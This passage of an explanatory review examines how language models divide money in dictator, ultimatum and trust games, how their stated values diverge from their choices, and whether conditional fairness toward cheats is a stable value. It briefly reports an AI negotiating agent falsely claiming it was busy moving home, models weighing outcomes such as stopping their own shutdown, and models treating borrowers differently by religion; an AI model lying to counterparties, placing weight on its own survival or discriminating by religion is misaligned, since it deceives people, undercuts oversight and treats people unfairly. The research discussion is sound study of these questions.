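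One of the most effective changes was making the AI shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them. It could also collect payment before placing an order. These measures limited what a dishonest customer could gain without requiring the shopkeeper to work out who was dishonest. Anthropic suspects that many of the failures came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Many of the customers were also trying to trick the shopkeeper, which would happen less often in a normal shop.

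### Agents that bargain for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then negotiated with each other on the employees' behalf without further human involvement. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods.

In two of the market's four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price in the market was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, between the same buyer and seller.

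These gaps are probably due to bargaining skill, because the experiment varied the agents' strength, not how trustworthy they seemed. But they show that someone can get a worse deal without noticing. Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average out to about 4, but participants' rankings of the runs did not show a clear difference either. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. If an agent gave less to people it distrusted, complaints might be a poor way to detect it.

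Unlike in the shop, pressure did not help in this market. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices had also been about $26 higher. Once the researchers adjusted for this, the instruction had no significant effect. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either. The agents did not check everything they were told. One said it had replied late because it was busy moving into a new home, which was untrue, and the two agents still reached a deal.

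### What people expect when a model divides their money

When a model divides money, people hold it to at least as high a standard as they would a person. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 1,153 people in the UK to rate how socially appropriate each way of splitting £10 in a dictator game would be. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so the ratings measure what they believed others find acceptable, which may differ from their own opinions.

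The equal split got the highest average rating whether a person or a model was dividing the money. But participants rated eight of the eleven splits lower when a model had made them, and only gifts of 8 pounds or more got similar ratings in both cases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was 0.17 for giving 2 pounds, 0.21 for giving 4 and 0.20 for giving 5, the equal split. Since even the equal split was rated lower, people seem to object partly to a model making the decision at all.

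A model that gave 2 pounds to a cheat might therefore face more criticism than a person who did the same. The survey cannot confirm this, because it gave respondents no information about the recipient's character. Niszczota and Antoniou mention that people sometimes consider a recipient less deserving, for example when the giver had to work for the money. A history of cheating might have a similar effect.

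The second experiment comes closer to conditional fairness, because refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game punishes the partner who made it. The 1,505 people surveyed in the US did not rate such refusals significantly differently when a model acted for someone than when a person acted for themselves. So people seem willing to let a model respond to how a partner treated the person it represents, but the result does not show that they would let it punish someone for cheating others.

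When a model made the offer, participants considered it more appropriate for a person to refuse, but only if the offer was generous. Ratings for refusing 6 or more out of 10 rose by 0.12 to 0.17, while ratings for refusing less than half did not change significantly. People may be suspicious of a machine that offers them more than half. Anger at being exploited by a machine would have made refusing low offers more acceptable.

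## Stated fairness values compared with choices

People expect a model to divide money at least as fairly as a person would. Developers have also published expectations, and Anthropic's include more caution towards people who show bad intentions. The size of the gap between a model's statements and its choices depends heavily on how researchers ask. Wording alone can change a model's offer by a fifth of the money or more, which makes small differences between trusted and distrusted partners hard to interpret.

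### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) describes the character and conduct the company wants from its model. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 16 shared values that Chiu and colleagues drew in 2025 from the two companies' principles. The list includes justice, respect, truthfulness and privacy, but the word "justice" doesn't settle whether a cheat should get as much as an honest person.

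According to an extract from Anthropic's constitution in the forum post *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Claude may be more cautious with operators (the businesses that build products on it) or users if they clearly have harmful or malicious intentions. Anthropic also wants Claude to be courteous to AI agents it does not work for.

The stated norm therefore includes conditional treatment, but the extra caution depends on clear bad intentions and covers only tasks related to them. Someone who wants to break into a neighbour's email might get less help with passwords, but the passage gives Claude no reason to translate that person's recipes carelessly. The passage is also meant to prevent harm, so it offers little guidance on how to split 10 dollars with a cheat, and a model that gave the cheat 2 dollars would neither follow nor violate it.

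Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that it wrote few precise rules because it wants models to apply broad principles in new situations, though it concedes that rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test. One unequal split with an honest partner would break a rule such as "split equally unless the partner has cheated". Under a broad principle, almost any single split could pass as good judgement, so only a pattern across many splits can show whether the model is following the principle.

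Anthropic also admits that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution and promises to report such cases, for example in system cards, its published reports on its models. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) cites a relevant result from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The model's preferences between pairs of options changed substantially depending on who asked and how, although Anthropic tested this only on a narrow set of questions about the model's welfare.

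### General principles and particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash about general principles, such as whether employees should be paid according to their contribution, and phrased each question 11 ways. They then gave the models concrete cases with two possible answers, each representing one of the competing principles.

Suppose a model favours pay by contribution over equal pay in 9 of the 11 general questions, but in only 5 of 10 concrete cases. The stated probability is 9/11, or 0.818, and the revealed probability is 0.5. The absolute deviation is the difference, 0.318. Gu and colleagues also use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of both options:

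0.5 × log(0.5/0.818) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.182) ≈ 0.11,

with logarithms to base 10. The result is zero if the stated and revealed probabilities match. It becomes large when a model often chooses an option that it almost never endorsed in general.

| | GPT-4.1, absolute deviation | GPT-4.1, KL | Gemini 2.0 Flash, absolute deviation | Gemini 2.0 Flash, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality and fairness | 0.203 | 0.367 | 0.248 | 0.091 |
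| Reciprocity | 0.617 | 1.306 | 0.288 | 0.143 |
| All categories | 0.371 | 0.697 | 0.355 | 0.424 |

The fairness gaps may be mostly due to chance. Gu and colleagues had only about five concrete cases for each general question about fairness. If a model favoured a principle with probability 0.8 both in general and in concrete cases, and each answer varied independently, the share of answers favouring the principle would differ by about 0.17 on average between samples of 11 and 5 answers.

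GPT-4.1's reciprocity gap is too large to dismiss in this way, although it is based on four general questions. The model's KL figure is less reliable. To avoid dividing by zero, Gu and colleagues add 0.001 to each stated probability, which limits the divergence to about 3. One of the four reciprocity questions reached that limit, so GPT-4.1 apparently always chose an option it had never endorsed. Adding 0.01 instead would have given the same answers a score of about 2.

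Some of the contradictions also depend on how Gu and colleagues matched cases to principles. GPT agreed that it can be acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then refused to steer a car into two people to save five. The researchers count this as a deviation, but someone could consistently accept the first trade and reject the second. GPT also endorsed pay by contribution. Asked why a colleague who contributed 5 percent less was demanding an equal bonus, it chose the answer that he wanted more money. When "you" made the same demand, it answered that performance is hard to measure. That is a self-serving double standard, but it concerns people's motives and doesn't contradict the principle about pay.

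Gu and colleagues also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to 84 percent of the general questions. They suspect that it learned in training to avoid commitments. But "it depends" would also be the accurate answer from a model that shares equally with honest partners and gives less to those who cheat.

### Letting models decline to choose

Mahajan and colleagues tested how much neutral answers matter. They had 24 models compare the 16 values in the abstract, two at a time, and then choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas. The comparisons gave each model's stated ranking of the values, and the choices gave its revealed ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

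When models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between their stated values and their choices varied widely between models. For Llama 3.1 405B, it was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions and still had to choose in the dilemmas. If a model has no view on whether creativity matters more than privacy, forcing it to pick one adds noise to its stated ranking. Allowing neutral answers removes that noise. Depending on the model, 48 to 100 percent of answers to the abstract questions were neutral.

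When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Mahajan and colleagues discard neutral answers, so they used only the few remaining choices to rank the values of a model that mostly answered "depends". The lower correlation therefore doesn't show that the models' values had become less consistent.

The most informative arrangement for fairness games is probably the one with free statements and forced choices, because a model dividing 10 dollars has to name an amount but need not have a general view about cheats. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable models' choices tended to match their statements better under this arrangement, with a correlation of 0.58. There was no clear relationship under the other two arrangements.

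Mahajan and colleagues then put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. If a model had simply failed to apply its values, the reminder should have brought its choices closer to them. This happened with a few small models, but many others, including all the Claude models, matched their stated rankings less well than before.

The values a model expresses also depend on the length of its answer. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) inferred the values of five small open models from short decisions in everyday dilemmas. They also had the models write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. The values inferred from short and long answers correlated only weakly. The order of arguments is a rough measure of preference, though, since a writer may put the most persuasive one first.

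### When the task changes

Trhlik and colleagues asked five models (two Llamas, a Qwen, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) to choose between two options. The models chose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no writing task. They made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, from "better vibes" to life expectancy. For each model and trait, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of task versions. They found significant differences in 37 percent of these tests overall, 55 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and 25 percent for the smaller Llama, so the more capable model was less stable here.

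The researchers also measured how much a model's choices changed for trivial reasons. For Llama 3.3 70B, the task made a significant difference in 37 percent of tests. Paraphrasing the question did so in 10 percent, and changing the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, did so in 5 percent. Chance would produce about 5 percent, because that was the threshold for significance. The paraphrasing figure comes from only 30 tests, but the task clearly had a larger effect.

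In the other experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals, preventing a death or stopping their own shutdown. Trhlik and colleagues scored each outcome by how often the model preferred it, with "no change" fixed at zero. The overall order changed little between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between any two. World events such as nuclear war kept nearly the same rank, but 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The order was least stable for animals, human lives and the model's own survival.

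The strength of the preferences changed more. Dividing one outcome's score by another's gives an exchange rate, such as how much money the model treats as equal to a life. The highest rate across the five tasks was 2.47 times the lowest for a typical pair of outcomes, and 1.89 times the lowest for money and human lives. Some of this spread must be noise, since the highest of five uncertain estimates always exceeds the lowest. Ratios also vary greatly when a score is close to zero. The average difference between two tasks was smaller, a factor of about 1.55 for a typical pair of outcomes.

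All five models rated countries in the Global South higher when writing a video script, and countries in the Global North higher when they had no writing task, relative to their own averages. Asking a question without a task is therefore also a context that affects the answer. The same may be true of a dictator game played without a task, so a model's gifts there may be a poor guide to how it would divide money as a bank's assistant.

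Trhlik and colleagues leave open why the choices changed. A model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what a Reddit user would choose, so its own preferences, if it has any, may not have changed. They also didn't vary how trustworthy anyone was, so their experiments show how much values can change with the task but not whether conditional fairness changes too.

### How much wording changes a gift

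Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, measured how wording affects choices in the dictator game itself. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each up to ten times on eight models. They also varied the sum, the currency and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). The models most often chose an equal split, and Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 rarely chose anything else. The amount Gemini 2.0 Flash gave varied sharply between versions with the same meaning, and it gave much more when the currency was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin". So if Gemini treats an honest partner and a cheat slightly differently, the difference could easily come from wording.

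*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compared ten models' offers in the two games, with sums from 20 to 200,000 rupees. A player who cares about money should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, because the other player can refuse the offer. Only five of the models consistently offered more in the ultimatum game, with one exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo at the largest sum.

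The table gives simple averages over the five sums, as percentages of the money. The last column shows the estimated effect, in percentage points, of adding "Respond as if you are human" near the end of the ultimatum instructions, which already began with almost the same words.

| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Effect of the repeated instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34 | 45 | +0.1 |
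| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 | 37 | +0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 | 25 | −2.5 |
| Opus 4.1 | 3 | 19 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | +7.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41 | 37 | −6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 35 | +5.1 |
| GPT-4 | 49 | 22 | +15.0 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35 | 5 | +30.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 2 | +3.4 |

The names follow the paper's main text, but the identifiers in its appendix suggest that "GPT-5.1" was GPT-5 and "Opus 4.1" was Opus 4.5.

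Repeating an instruction changed the offers of Opus, DeepSeek-R1, Sonnet and Kimi more than giving the partner the power to refuse did. Repeating it had almost no effect on the offers of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so sensitivity to wording has to be measured separately for each model.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that the five models that offered less in the ultimatum game failed to grasp the threat of refusal. The instructions could also explain the lower offers. They recommend giving the minimum in both games, but the ultimatum version includes a longer argument for doing so, based on the idea that a responder who wants money should accept any offer. The instructions came from an experiment in India whose designers wanted to provoke low offers. GPT-4 may have understood the game and followed the advice. Either way, researchers can't assume that a model's dictator gift reflects its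 fairness and that any extra amount in the ultimatum game reflects fear of refusal.

Running the same prompt many times doesn't reveal this kind of instability. As dictator, Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half when it had 200 rupees and exactly a fifth when it had 2,000, in all 300 runs of each. A researcher who tested only one of these sums would have concluded either that Sonnet always shares equally or that it is reliably stingy, depending on the sum.

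A trust effect smaller than the wording effect is weak evidence. Suppose harmless rewordings make a model's gifts vary with a standard deviation of 1 dollar. If one prompt describes an honest partner and a separately worded prompt describes a cheat, the difference between the two gifts has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 dollars, even if the model ignores honesty. A gap of 1 dollar between the partners would be almost no evidence that the model responds to honesty, and running each prompt a thousand times wouldn't help because the wording would stay the same.

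Writing 50 versions of each description would reduce the uncertainty to 1.41/√50, or 0.20 dollars, which would make a gap of 1 dollar convincing. Changing only the word "honest" to "dishonest" in the same text also cancels most of the wording effect. Researchers still need several texts, because a model that gives the dishonest partner 3 dollars less in one text and 1 dollar more in another isn't following a consistent rule.

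Trust can have a real but small effect that matters little to the person receiving the money. For example, a record of honesty might get an applicant 1 dollar more, while a better-worded prompt might get them 2 dollars more.

### What models take fairness to mean

A model may also look unfair because it defines fairness differently. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide objects "fairly" among people who valued them differently. The models tended to maximise the total value people received, even when some got very little.

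Suppose Ana values three objects at 6, 5 and 4, and Ben values them at 5, 4 and 3. Giving everything to Ana produces the highest possible total value, 15, but leaves Ben with nothing. Giving Ana the first object and Ben the other two lowers the total to 13, but meets a common fairness standard called envy-freeness up to one good. Ana envies Ben because she values her own share at 6 and his at 9. The standard allows this because, without the object she values most, his share would be worth only 4 to her. Ben doesn't envy Ana, since he values his own share at 7 and hers at 5.

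Cookson and colleagues scored each division by how close it came to the highest total and to this envy standard. The table compares the models with an algorithm that maximises the product of everyone's values, and so leaves someone with nothing only when that is unavoidable.

| | Share of the highest possible total | Closeness to the envy standard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 36% |
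| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94% | 17% |
| Algorithm | 86% | 100% |

The models' choices differed little between dividing heirlooms among siblings and dividing machines among teams. Defining the envy standard in the prompt helped somewhat. GPT-4o and Gemini did best when the prompt presented the task as a mathematical problem and never mentioned fairness, though Claude still favoured the total. This suggests that mentioning fairness had led GPT-4o and Gemini towards a high total.

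Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, also found that models favour efficiency and tolerate large inequalities, but mainly when nobody explicitly asks them to be fair. Hosseini and Khanna used a small set of problems written by hand, whereas Cookson and colleagues generated tens of thousands, including many where it was hard to achieve both a high total and little envy. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier.

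A model that maximises the total might not split money equally. In a plain dictator game, every split of 10 dollars has the same total, so the model would have no reason to prefer 5 and 5. If the experimenter tripled whatever the model gave, the model would give everything away. How it treated partners would depend on how much good the money would do, so it might give a poor cheat more than a rich honest person. This is another reason to keep the partners' needs equal when testing the effect of honesty.

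A description in the prompt can also change what a model judges fair. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) tested how models judge allocations when the prompt describes a "generous" or "selfish" persona. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, judged all the allocations in the "proportional" category fair without a persona description, but only 3 percent of them fair with the selfish one. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure fell only from 82 to 77 percent. Describing a partner might therefore change what a model like Phi-4 considers a fair share, as well as how willing it is to give one.

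### Recognising a famous game

Economists have written about these games for decades, so a model's training data may include the typical results, and the model may repeat them. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in the experiment by Polachek and colleagues shows that this can happen. The instructions never named the ultimatum game, but the model identified it and wrote that people usually offer 30 to 40 percent and that responders often reject offers below 20 percent. It also considered whether the experiment was testing if participants would follow the advice to offer the minimum.

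DeepSeek-R1 recognised the game but went back and forth between the theoretical answer, 1 rupee out of 20, and offers more typical of people, 5 to 10 rupees. Both published examples favour 5 rupees, but its most common offer across the experiment was 1 rupee. Since the instructions also asked it to respond as a human, its choice in a given run may show whether it relied on theory or on human behaviour, rather than how much it cares about the responder.

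Researchers can test whether a model is reciting a familiar answer by changing the game so that the answer is wrong. Suppose a model playing the dictator has 10 dollars and the recipient already has 4. A model that applies a rule of equal outcomes should give 3, which leaves both players with 7. A model that repeats the familiar answer of "half" will give 5, which leaves it with 5 and the recipient with 9.

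The trust game allows a similar test. If the experimenter halves the transfer instead of tripling it, a sender who starts with 10 and passes *x* ends with 10 − *x* + 0.5*rx*, where *r* is the fraction returned. The sender loses money even if an honest receiver returns everything. A model that still sends more to honest partners can't be doing so because it has correctly calculated that it will earn more. It may be rewarding their honesty, or repeating what people do in the standard game.

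The opposite approach is to keep the payoffs and disguise the game, for example as two colleagues dividing leftover printing credit. A model that relies on the famous version may then behave differently, but the new story could also bring in its own norms, as the Reddit posts and school essays did. The test would be more useful if several altered and disguised versions included the honest and dishonest partners. For example, when the recipient starts with 4 dollars, a model that shares equally only with honest people should give an honest recipient 3 dollars and a dishonest one less. If it gives the honest recipient 5 dollars and the dishonest one 2, as it might in the standard game, it has probably learned typical amounts for each kind of person without working out what an equal share would be.

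## When a value that varies with context is still a stable value

A model that gives 5 dollars to an honest partner and 2 to a cheat may still have a stable fairness value. The different gifts would rule out a stable value only if that value required the same gift both times, as "equal shares for everyone" does. Similarly, a thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heating on and off as the room temperature changes, while its setting stays the same.

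The opposite inference, that gifts which vary with context reflect a stable value, is just as weak. Anyone can invent a rule afterwards that fits a handful of gifts, even random ones, so calling a model's fairness "conditional" explains nothing unless some results would count against it. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about the same problem in people.

### The debate about human character

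Gilbert Harman (in a 1999 paper) and John Doris (in a 2002 book) argued that people's behaviour varies too much with the situation to support the usual idea of character. *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of Doris's book, distinguishes stability from consistency. A person's honesty is stable if they are honest each time a similar situation comes up, and consistent if they are honest across very different situations, including ones that make honesty hard. Doris accepts that people can be stable in this sense but denies that most are consistent.

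Much of the evidence concerns helping. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris, 1998) starts with an experiment in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had just found a planted dime in the coin slot helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had found nothing. In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, 63 percent of unhurried passers-by and 10 percent of hurried ones helped someone in apparent distress. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65 percent of participants gave what they took to be 450-volt shocks because an experimenter insisted. People Milgram asked to predict the result expected at most 1 or 2 percent to go that far.

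Some of this evidence is shaky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) mentions problems with replicating the phone booth result, though other studies of mood and helping found a similar pattern. Most critics, however, dispute the interpretation. *Errors about errors* objects that the experiments don't account for how participants understood the situation. Someone in Milgram's laboratory may have been compassionate but thought, wrongly, that following instructions mattered more. Kamtekar, in *Situationism and Virtue Ethics on the Content of Our Character*, attributes inconsistent behavior to obstacles that keep people from reasoning well about what to do, rather than to a lack of character.

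Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, argued that each person's behaviour varies across situations in a stable pattern, which they described as a profile of the form "if this situation, then that behaviour". Their main evidence came from a six-week summer camp, where researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours and recorded how the child behaved in five situations, such as when a peer teased them or an adult praised them. The researchers compared each child with the camp average for each situation, then checked whether the child's pattern in one set of observations matched the pattern in another.

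One child was much more verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less aggressive than average when a peer made a friendly approach. The two halves of that child's record correlated at 0.89. Another child was most aggressive when peers were friendly. The average correlation, which would be zero if such differences were only noise, was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance and 0.19 for prosocial talk, the behaviour closest to sharing. At 0.19, one half of the record accounts for less than 4 percent of the variation in the other, so the camp data are much better evidence of stable profiles for aggression than for kindness.

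Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of 63 college students. Students who considered themselves consistently conscientious were no more consistent across situations than the others, but their if-then profiles, the patterns in how their behaviour changed with the situation, were much more stable, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Similarly, a model that calls itself fair could be right even if its gifts vary, provided they vary in a stable pattern.

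Doris can accept all this, because he allows for "local" traits tied to narrow situations, such as being "dime-finding, dropped-paper compassionate". A person with that trait follows a stable if-then rule, but few people would call them compassionate. A stable profile therefore shows that behaviour isn't random, but whether it expresses a value such as fairness depends on the condition in the rule.

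### Four tests for conditional fairness

A conditional value has the form "if the partner meets condition *C*, share less". Each test below rules out a different way a model's gifts could vary without such a value.

Researchers should be able to say in advance what a model's behavior depends on, because any pattern can be described as a rule afterward. For example, they might predict that a model will give half to most people and a fifth to anyone who has broken an agreement, then test that prediction with new partners.

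The gifts should depend on relevant evidence. Nine broken agreements should lower a gift at least as much as one, and a documented record should count for more than a rumour. If an accusation turns out to be false, the gift should recover.

Irrelevant features, such as the partner's name or the font of the prompt, should also not affect the model's behavior. Some random variation is unavoidable, so researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they will disregard.

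Finally, the behaviour should recur when the condition recurs, in a new conversation with a new partner and a different story. The camp researchers checked this by comparing separate sets of observations, but they also subtracted the average for each situation to find what made each child distinctive. Researchers studying fairness should skip that step, because if every model gave cheats 3 dollars less, subtracting the average would erase that pattern.

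The dime-finder's rule, helping others after finding a coin, is easy to state and recurs reliably, but it depends on the coin rather than on any relevant evidence. Doris's chapter adds that behaviour is good evidence of a trait mainly where many people would act otherwise. An even split with an undescribed stranger reveals little about a particular model, since most models choose it. How the model treats a charming cheat and a rude but honest partner would be more informative.

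### The tests applied to four cases

The easiest case is cooperation that depends on whether a partner has defected. Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated after a partner cooperated and rarely after a partner defected. Researchers can state that condition in advance, the partner's conduct is relevant evidence, and the pattern appeared over many games. The pattern would fully qualify as a stable value if changing names and wording made no difference. Gemini 3 Pro followed a similar pattern but defected against everyone in the last round, so its rule was apparently to cooperate if the partner had cooperated and more rounds would follow. That rule is also stable, but it is probably strategic.

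A description of a partner as having low integrity is relevant, but it is second-hand evidence. All five of Lerman and Dover's models lent less to borrowers they rated as dishonest, which fits a rule anyone could have predicted. But integrity had no measurable effect on GPT-4o mini's donations, so its response to dishonesty did not recur when the decision changed from lending to donating. The scenarios did not vary the quality of the evidence, so they don't show whether the models weighed it. A model that cut its gift as much for one sentence from the partner's rival as for a court record would be reacting to the accusation without weighing the evidence for it.

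A partner's religion should not affect how a model treats them, even if the effect is consistent. If a model always lent more to Jewish borrowers than to equally trustworthy Christian ones, as some did on average, its rule would be like the dime-finder's, stable but based on something irrelevant. GPT-5 lent less to Muslims but donated more to them, so even the direction of the effect was not stable.

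If rewording a prompt adds no information about the partner but reliably changes how much a model gives, that is evidence that the model isn't following a rule about partners. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". Researchers first need to exclude rewordings that carry information, as the name "Community Game" may have done for students in the study by Liberman, Samuels and Ross.

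Changes of task are harder to classify, because a model could have good reason to be more careful with a bank's money than with its own. But Trhlik and colleagues found that the writing task significantly changed models' choices in 31 percent of tests about countries' levels of democracy or life expectancy, compared with 40 percent of tests about matters of taste. Life expectancy in Japan doesn't depend on whether the model is writing a school essay, so no sensible condition could justify those changes.

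### Whether conditional fairness is fair

A model could pass all four tests and still treat people badly. *Character and Consistency* makes this point about integrity with the example of a Nazi who stays true to his loathsome principles by refusing every bribe to spare Jews.

On one view, a model should give everyone an equal share, whatever their character. The best argument for this is that the partner's past has nothing to do with the money. A cheat owes something to the people he cheated, but the model isn't one of them, and giving him 3 dollars less does nothing for the victims. If the cut is a punishment, nobody has heard his side or decided when it ends. If many businesses use the model, it might also repeat the cut every time he deals with one of them, so a single offence could cost him 3 dollars hundreds of times.

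Defenders of conditional fairness can reply that withholding a gift is not a punishment, because nobody had a right to the gift. This is a good answer when the model gives away its own money or a user's, but not when it distributes wages or public benefits, because people have a claim to those regardless of their honesty elsewhere.

On the other view, reciprocity is part of fairness. People who share give something up on the understanding that others will do the same, and someone who takes without giving has broken that understanding. Treating him like everyone else is unfair to those who kept to it, and it rewards cheating. Suppose helping costs 1 dollar and is worth 3 to the recipient, and people receive help whether or not they give it. A person who gives and receives help once gains 2 dollars, while someone who only receives it gains 3.

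Giving a cheat a smaller share usually goes well beyond what protection from exploitation requires. A model can refuse to risk money on a cheat and still share equally with him in a dictator game, where he has no opportunity to exploit anyone. The remaining reason to give him less is deterrence, which works only if his record is accurate, he knows about it and he can repair it by behaving better. Deterrence also requires donors to recognise when a refusal to give is justified.

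Under both views, therefore, it is wrong to give a partner a smaller share because of their religion, and a model may avoid risking money on a known cheat. The views differ on how to divide money when there is no such risk. The case for equal shares then seems stronger whenever the model knows the partner only from an unverified description, because the deterrence argument depends on a reliable record and the partner can't dispute the description.

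### Self-confirming distrust

An accurate record of a partner's behavior can still mislead, because the model's own distrust may have caused that behavior. For example, a model might play repeated trust games in which it gets 10 dollars each round and whatever it sends its partner is tripled. It sends 4 dollars for every ten percentage points above 20 percent that it expects the partner to return, up to the full 10 dollars. The partner rewards generosity by returning 10 percent of the tripled sum plus 4 percentage points for each dollar sent. After each round, the model expects the partner to return the same fraction next time. The table shows what happens with the same model and partner when the model starts from two different expectations.

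| Round | Expects | Sends | Receives back | Expects | Sends | Receives back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | $8.00 | 42% | 33% | $5.20 | 31% |
| 2 | 42% | $8.80 | 45% | 31% | $4.32 | 27% |
| 3 | 45% | $10.00 | 50% | 27% | $2.91 | 22% |
| 4 | 50% | $10.00 | 50% | 22% | $0.66 | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | $10.00 | 50% | 13% | $0.00 | – |

With the lower estimate, the partner returns a little less than expected every time, so the model seems to have been too trusting. By the fifth round the model sends nothing and can learn nothing more. It has followed relevant evidence throughout, and it would pass the other three tests as well. But it mistakenly treats the partner's returns as a fact about the partner alone, when they were partly a response to its own small transfers.

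The model could have tested its estimate by sending all $10 in the first round. At the 33 percent return it expected, it would have got back $9.90, a loss of 10 cents. The partner would actually have returned $15. With a real cheat who returned a tenth of what it received, the same test would have cost $7, so the test makes sense early in a long relationship but not in a single encounter.

The loop is more serious when the first estimate of a partner's trustworthiness comes from a stereotype. If a model sends less to partners of one religion and they return less in response, religion will appear to predict trustworthiness in the records. A later model that learns from those records could then appear to be following the evidence when it sends those partners less. Researchers can detect the loop by choosing the first transfers at random and comparing how partners of different religions respond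 to equal amounts.

Expectations can also improve behaviour. The philosopher Mark Alfano argues that attributing virtues to people can be self-fulfilling, because adults become more generous when told they are generous. The partner in the table would have responded this way, since one generous transfer would have been enough to make them return half of the money.

### The objection from role-play

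In many of these experiments, the model plays a part, such as a study participant or an invented person with a job and a background. When it gives less to a partner who cheated, it may be acting as that character would. If so, the experiments measure how well models portray people and provide little evidence about the models' own values.

Trhlik and colleagues accept part of this objection. They note that assigning a persona reliably shifts a model's values, as expected when a prompt tells the model to be someone else. They therefore changed the task without assigning a persona, and the model's preferences still shifted. The general pattern also held when models answered with a single token, so it did not depend on their first writing a passage in the style of the task. But the video script required the model to speak as the user who would deliver it, which is close to assigning a persona.

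Removing every role may be impossible, because the helpful assistant that answers when nobody assigns a role is itself a role that developers trained. A model's "own" values are therefore best understood as those that persist across roles, along with what it does as the ordinary assistant. Whether a decision reflects the model's own values or an assigned role hardly matters to someone whose loan application it has just cut, because that person loses the money in both cases.

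Researchers can measure what persists across roles. If a model gave a cheat about 3 dollars less than an honest partner whether it played a nurse, a trader or no one in particular, the difference would be hard to attribute to any one role. If the gap were 5 dollars for a judge and zero for a nun, the role would explain most of it. Roles that conflict with the value would provide stronger evidence. A ruthless trader would keep all the money in a dictator game, so a model told to play one would be departing from its role if it still gave honest partners more than cheats. Researchers could also look for the same pattern when a model acts as itself with real customers, as Claude did in Anthropic's shop, provided that honest and dishonest customers made the same requests.
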